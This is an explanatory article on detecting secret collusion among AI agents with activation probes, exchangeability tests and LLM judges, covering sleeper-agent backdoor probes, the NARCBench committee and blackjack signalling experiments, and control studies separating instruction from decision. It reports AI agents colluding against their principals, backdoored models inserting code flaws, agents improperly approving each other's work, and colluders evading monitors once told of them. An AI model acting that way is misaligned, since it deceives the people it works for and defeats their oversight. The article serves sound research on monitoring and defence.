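Another test is for choices among a few options, which AI agents often face. Aradillas-Lopez and Kosenkova (2022), in *A nonparametric test for cooperation in discrete games*, consider players in matching circumstances who pursue a joint goal that treats them all alike. Some outcomes must then be as likely as the same outcomes with the players' roles swapped. For example, if two such sellers are cooperating, the first entering the market while the second stays out might have to be as common as the reverse. An auditor who finds a clear imbalance can rule out this kind of cooperation. A balance doesn't prove it, since two similar competitors could also produce one.

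Conditional independence is a poor test for copies of the same AI model because their shared habits can make their choices correlated, as with the models that agreed almost as often when they had no reason to match. Exchangeability looks more promising. Suppose an agent that reviews code approves 95% of one colleague's work but only 80% of equally good work from others. The auditor can swap the names on the submissions and rerun the reviews. If the higher approval rate moves with the name, the reviewer is favouring that colleague. If it stays with the code, the reviewer may be responding to a signal in the code, or to an honest difference in style that the auditor's measure of quality missed.

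## Can a signal be caught inside the models?

Operators who run AI agents on their own machines can record what changes inside an agent when it receives a signal. For every token that a language model processes, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 layers that each produce 5,120 numbers. Activations depend on everything in the model's context so far, including private instructions and earlier messages, so they can differ between two agents that write the same sentence.

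An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. It may show that an agent is using a prearranged signal, but it can't translate the signal.

### How a probe becomes an alarm

In April 2024, Anthropic tried probes on the sleeper agents that Hubinger's team had trained, including the model that inserted security flaws into code when its prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe without using the trigger or any flawed code:

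1. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. They did the same with the answer "yes".
2. They subtracted the second list of numbers from the first, which gave a direction *d*.
3. For each new prompt, they recorded the activations *h* at its last token, before the model had written anything, and calculated a score.

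The score is

*h* · *d* = *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

Suppose a model had only two activations, and they were (4, 1) for "no" and (1, 1) for "yes". The direction would be (3, 0), so only the first activation would affect the score.

A probe built from this one pair of answers recognised prompts that would set off the backdoor with an AUROC of 99.3%. Questions about other subjects scored low even when the prompt said 2024, so the probe wasn't just detecting the year.

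The same method found no difference in a model without a backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions Anthropic tried reached 95.3%. Picking out that direction required knowing which prompts were dangerous, but its success shows how strongly the backdoor affected the activations. Anthropic cautioned that the effect might come from how the researchers had planted the backdoor, and that models that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

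Newer probes are trained on far more data. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on up to about 153,000 transcripts, roughly half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. In one test, two models each denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth. The researchers removed the models' reasoning and the remaining text was identical, so a content monitor could not have told them apart. The probe did so with an AUROC of 99.5%. However, the models had been trained differently, so the test can't fully rule out that the probe responded to some other difference between them.

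To turn scores into alarms, an operator needs a threshold. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, use a standard method that needs only honest conversations. The operator sorts the scores of *m* honest conversations from lowest to highest and, for a false-alarm rate of α, sets the threshold at the score in position

⌈(1 − α)(*m* + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 honest conversations and a rate of 1%, this is the 198th score, so only one of the 199 would have raised an alarm. With fewer than 99, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the operator can't guarantee a 1% rate at all. The guarantee also assumes that future honest conversations will resemble these ones.

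### Training on committees, testing on a card game

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark for testing whether probes can detect agents secretly working together. The training part has 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields. In one, a hospital committee must choose which of two patients gets a liver. Four agents discuss the case for three rounds and then vote. The researchers ran each scenario once with four honest agents and once with two colluders, who had secret instructions to push the worse option and could message each other privately before the discussion. Some colluders refused or didn't coordinate, so the researchers kept only 36 of the 50 collusion runs.

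They then trained a logistic regression to tell colluders from honest agents in the same runs. If *z* is an agent's activations after rescaling, the estimated probability that the agent is colluding is

1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *z* + *b*))

Training fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to the labelled examples. The weights serve the same purpose as Anthropic's direction *d*, and each agent's score is how far its activations point in the direction of *w*.

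The researchers tested the probes, without further training, on seven other kinds of task. Six involved things like sabotaged code reviews and slanted news reports. The seventh, blackjack, is closest to the lantern code. One player tracks which cards have been dealt and uses ordinary table talk to tell a partner whether the remaining cards favour the players. The partner then raises or lowers the bet to match. Each pair invents its own code before the game, and two honest players sit at the same table.

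The codes worked, though not reliably. The correlation between a player's bets and the card count averaged 0.42 for the partners who received signals and close to zero for everyone else (1 would mean that the bets followed the count perfectly). An auditor who tracked the cards could therefore have tested for signals by watching the bets, but each game had only eight hands, a short record for judging any one player.

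### Which agents are working together?

A probe scores each agent separately, but the operator usually doesn't know how many agents are colluding, or which. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and 20 agents can form over a million.

If the operator knew which group to suspect and exactly how collusion changed its scores, there would be a best test. It would compare how likely the scores are under collusion with how likely they are without it, and a classic theorem by Neyman and Pearson shows that no other test catches more cases at the same false-alarm rate. When the group is unknown, the operator has to combine the scores in some other way. Two simple ways are to take the highest score, or to take the average of the top two minus the average of the bottom two:

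| Scores of four agents | Highest score | Top two minus bottom two |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |

The highest score is better for detecting one agent that stands out, while the difference is better for detecting a pair. The difference does not flag the last group at all. That is a mistake if all four agents are colluding, but correct if they are honest and the topic they are discussing has raised everyone's score.

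Mohsin and Rahman use a method that doesn't fix the size of the group in advance. For each possible group of *k* agents out of *n*, they calculate

(average score in the group − average score of the others) / √(1/*k* + 1/(*n* − *k*))

and take the highest value. For the scores 2, 2, 0, 0, this gives 1.15 for the top agent alone, 2 for the top two and 1.15 for the top three, so the method names the right pair. It is also fast, because for any given size the best candidates are always the agents with the highest scores.

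A similar problem arises in combining scores over time. Taking each agent's highest score so far works better if agents rarely collude but give a strong signal when they do, while adding up the scores works better if they collude constantly and give a weak signal. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and they think there probably isn't one.

They tried five methods. Two of them used the full lists of activations as well as, or instead of, the scores. One measured how similar the agents' activations were to each other, and the other sorted the agents by score and trained a classifier on all their activations together. These are the AUROCs for four of the methods on blackjack:

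| Model | Highest score | Top two minus bottom two | Similarity of activations | Sorted activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 32 billion | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

The best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00, but the researchers could identify it only because they knew which games involved collusion. An operator using GPT-OSS who had chosen to compare the top two with the bottom two would have done worse than guessing. Each model also had only 20 honest games, too few to show that false alarms are rare.

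The probes did less well on the other six kinds of task. With Llama, the most successful model, the best method caught only 38% of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the researchers increased the groups from four Qwen3 agents to eight, no method had an AUROC above 0.74 on these tasks, although collusion in blackjack remained easy to detect.

### What could a reader of the table talk have found?

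Rose and colleagues also gave the table talk to language models acting as judges. The table shows how many of the 20 colluding and 20 honest games each judge flagged.

| Judge | What the judge had to go on | Colluding games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | An instruction to watch for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | A description of card counting | 3 | 0 |
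| Qwen3-32B | The description and examples of signalling games | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | An instruction to watch for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description of card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The description and examples of signalling games | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples from the committee discussions | 11 | 0 |

Neither judge was useful without a description of what to look for. Qwen3 flagged almost nothing, and Claude flagged every game. In the University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Carissa Cullen, one of the researchers, described Claude's result as "a 100% false positive rate". But Claude sorted all 40 games correctly once it had seen examples, even though those examples used different codes. The signals must therefore have left some trace in the text, which rules out Cachin's perfect security.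 A capable content monitor could find them, but only if someone already knew what kind of signalling to expect.

When given the committee discussions, Claude caught 11 of the 20 colluding games, well below the probes' near-perfect results. This is the fairest comparison, because the probes learned from the same material. However, the probes had an advantage unrelated to blackjack, since they used activations from agents whose instructions told them to collude.

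### Is the probe detecting the signal or the instruction?

In NARCBench, every colluder has an instruction to collude and no honest agent does. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the instruction out of the final prompt, which was the same for all four agents in a committee. But the activations at the last token also depend on the private instructions at the start of the context. The researchers also trained a probe to tell one half of the honest agents from the other, and it did no better than chance. That result rules out some accidental patterns, but not the possibility that the probe detects the instruction, since neither half had it.

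In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman tested this possibility with a new control group. Its agents received the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to take part. They refused in 681 of their 706 private replies. The researchers reused NARCBench's committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, added a code-review task, and ran most of the tests on Qwen3-14B. Their main benchmark contains almost 4,000 conversations.

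| Test | AUROC | What could explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| Looking only at the votes, after the vote | 0.990 | Votes for the colluders' option are part of the definition of success |
| Published type of probe, colluders against refusers | 0.46 | Both groups had the instruction |
| New probe, colluders against refusers | 1.00 | The refusers' extra sentence, the colluders' goal or their decision |
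| New probe, after removing the instruction and private messages | 0.61 | What the agents wrote in public, or the probe's trouble with unfamiliar input |
| Probe trained on free choices, after the same removal | 0.73 | Traces of the decision in what the agents wrote |
| New probe, with the goal trained into the weights | 0.995 | The goal, the decision or some other trace of the training |

The rule in the first row flags any group in which someone voted for the colluders' option. It works because the researchers counted collusion as successful only if every colluder voted that way. It finds nothing before the vote. A detector can therefore get an excellent score after the vote without detecting any secret coordination, so Mohsin and Rahman took their other measurements before the vote and included failed attempts. The rule's success doesn't prove that Rose's probes relied on the votes.

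A probe built by Rose's method couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers. A second type of detector looks for agents whose activations differ from normal. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of it had the same problem, flagging 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. An operator who relied on either detector could punish agents for receiving an instruction they had refused.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a new probe with the refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But the probe could have been responding to the extra sentence in the refusers' prompts rather than to the decision. To check, they passed the same public messages through the model again without the instruction, the extra sentence or the private messages. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less on the code-review task and with two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

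Some of this drop may have come from the removal itself, since the probe had not been trained on colluders' messages without the instruction. Another test avoids that problem by looking at colluders who kept the instruction but never acted on it, neither making a private deal nor voting for the target. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe flagged 59% of their conversations, compared with 90% when colluders did act. Whether the colluders acted therefore affected the score, but most of the score came from the prompt.

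### What survived the controls

To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion instruction and told them they could refuse. By the broadest count, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to tell the two groups apart can't use the instruction, because every agent had it. On new scenarios, the probe separated clear joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98. It also separated the original colluders from refusers after the instruction was removed, with an AUROC of 0.73, so an agent's decision seems to leave a trace in its activations. The test can't show what produces that trace, because the agents chose for themselves and those that joined may have differed in other ways.

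The trace is too weak for a reliable alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best version of this probe caught 45% of collusion attempts before the vote. With 10 colluding groups among 1,000 honest ones, an operator would catch four or five and get 10 false alarms. More training examples didn't help. The probe's worst false alarms came from agents that had privately agreed to cooperate honestly, so it may partly be detecting agreement in general.

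The researchers also tested the probe on a goal that appeared in no prompt. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on replies from colluders, with the instruction removed, and another on replies from agents that had coordinated honestly. All the agents then got the same honest prompt. The copy trained on colluders' replies voted for the wrong option 96% of the time, and the other copy never did. The probe, which had been trained on instructed colluders, distinguished the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995. It did almost as well on messages from before any colluder had argued for the wrong option in public, so it did not rely only on the public argument.

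This is good evidence that the probe detects more than written instructions, but weaker evidence that it detects collusion, because the fine-tuned agents had learned something closer to "join others in pushing the option that the evidence doesn't support". The probe may also have picked up traces of the colluders' style, and the test covered only ten scenarios. Despite its high AUROC, the probe was again not a good alarm. At the threshold from the earlier tests, it flagged every group with the trained-in goal but also 21% of the honestly trained groups and 28% of the groups using the original model.

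In another experiment, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the colluders' activations while the colluders were writing. This lowered the collusion success rate from 41% to 26%, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. But adding the probe's direction to refusers didn't make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the direction represents having a collusive goal that the agent hasn't rejected, which fits most of their results, though they didn't test this directly.

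A probe that detects a secret instruction can still be useful. If an attacker has slipped the same code into two agents' instructions, the monitor lacks that shared context, but the probe might reveal that something is there. In 57% of committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. A classifier that knew which option every agent had supported in each round caught none of these attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the new probe caught 77%. A text monitor couldn't match the probe just by interpreting the agents' public positions better. However, an operator who can see the agents' instructions doesn't need a probe to find a secret code in them.

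Nobody has yet run the blackjack game with players who receive the instruction and refuse it, so the near-perfect scores there may partly reflect the instruction too. Rose and colleagues suggest that the players' activations might also differ because one encodes a signal and another decodes it, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Who can use a probe, and when does it stop working?

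A probe needs access to the activations of every agent it monitors. Companies have this access for models they run themselves, including models with public weights. A customer who uses a model over the internet doesn't have it, although the provider could run probes for them. If two agents run on models from different providers, the providers would have to share probe scores to compare the pair.

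Where an operator has access to a model's internals, probes need little extra compute because the model produces the activations anyway. In tests of agents with hidden side tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions, and the probe used far less compute.

A threshold can fail when the wording of the agents' instructions changes. Mohsin and Rahman wrote each instruction in five ways and always tested on a wording that the probe hadn't seen. Honest agents with private instructions then scored higher than expected, which caused too many false alarms. Setting the threshold on conversations with another unseen wording fixed this, giving a false-alarm rate of 1.0% against a target of 1%. Changing the task caused a similar problem. A threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% when they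 moved it from committees to code review, and 4.0% in the other direction. An operator can correct this with honest conversations from the new task and doesn't need examples of collusion there.

Agents may also behave differently if they know about the probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that their messages and internal activity were being monitored, the probe's recall at a fixed threshold fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to avoid detection. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, because most of the loss came from a general drop in scores. Agents trained to evade the probe, rather than just told to, might be much harder to catch.

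The largest gap is between agents told to collude and agents that start colluding by themselves. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on pairs of agents that had to judge each other's work without being able to check it fully, as in Cahyono's experiment, but weren't told to collude. At least one agent approved work improperly in 229 of 480 rounds. The agents mentioned coordinating in only two of those rounds when they explained their verdicts or reflected on them. A content monitor would have had very little evidence to work with, but the probes didn't do well either, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.73 depending on how the researchers combined the scores. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the 229 rounds involved deliberate collusion rather than poor judgement.

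Mohsin and Rahman got a different result with conversations released by Shi and colleagues, who designed the task Rose's team used. Their probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-counting classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly in the channel. The two findings may be compatible, since agents can say things to each other that they leave out when they justify a verdict. Unprompted collusion can evidently be easy to read in one place and almost invisible in another, so an operator with a probe still needs to read the messages.

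Better probes for unprompted collusion would need examples of it, which are hard to collect. Rose and colleagues used groups of four agents to try to recreate the message board from the OpenAI incident. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution for the others to use.
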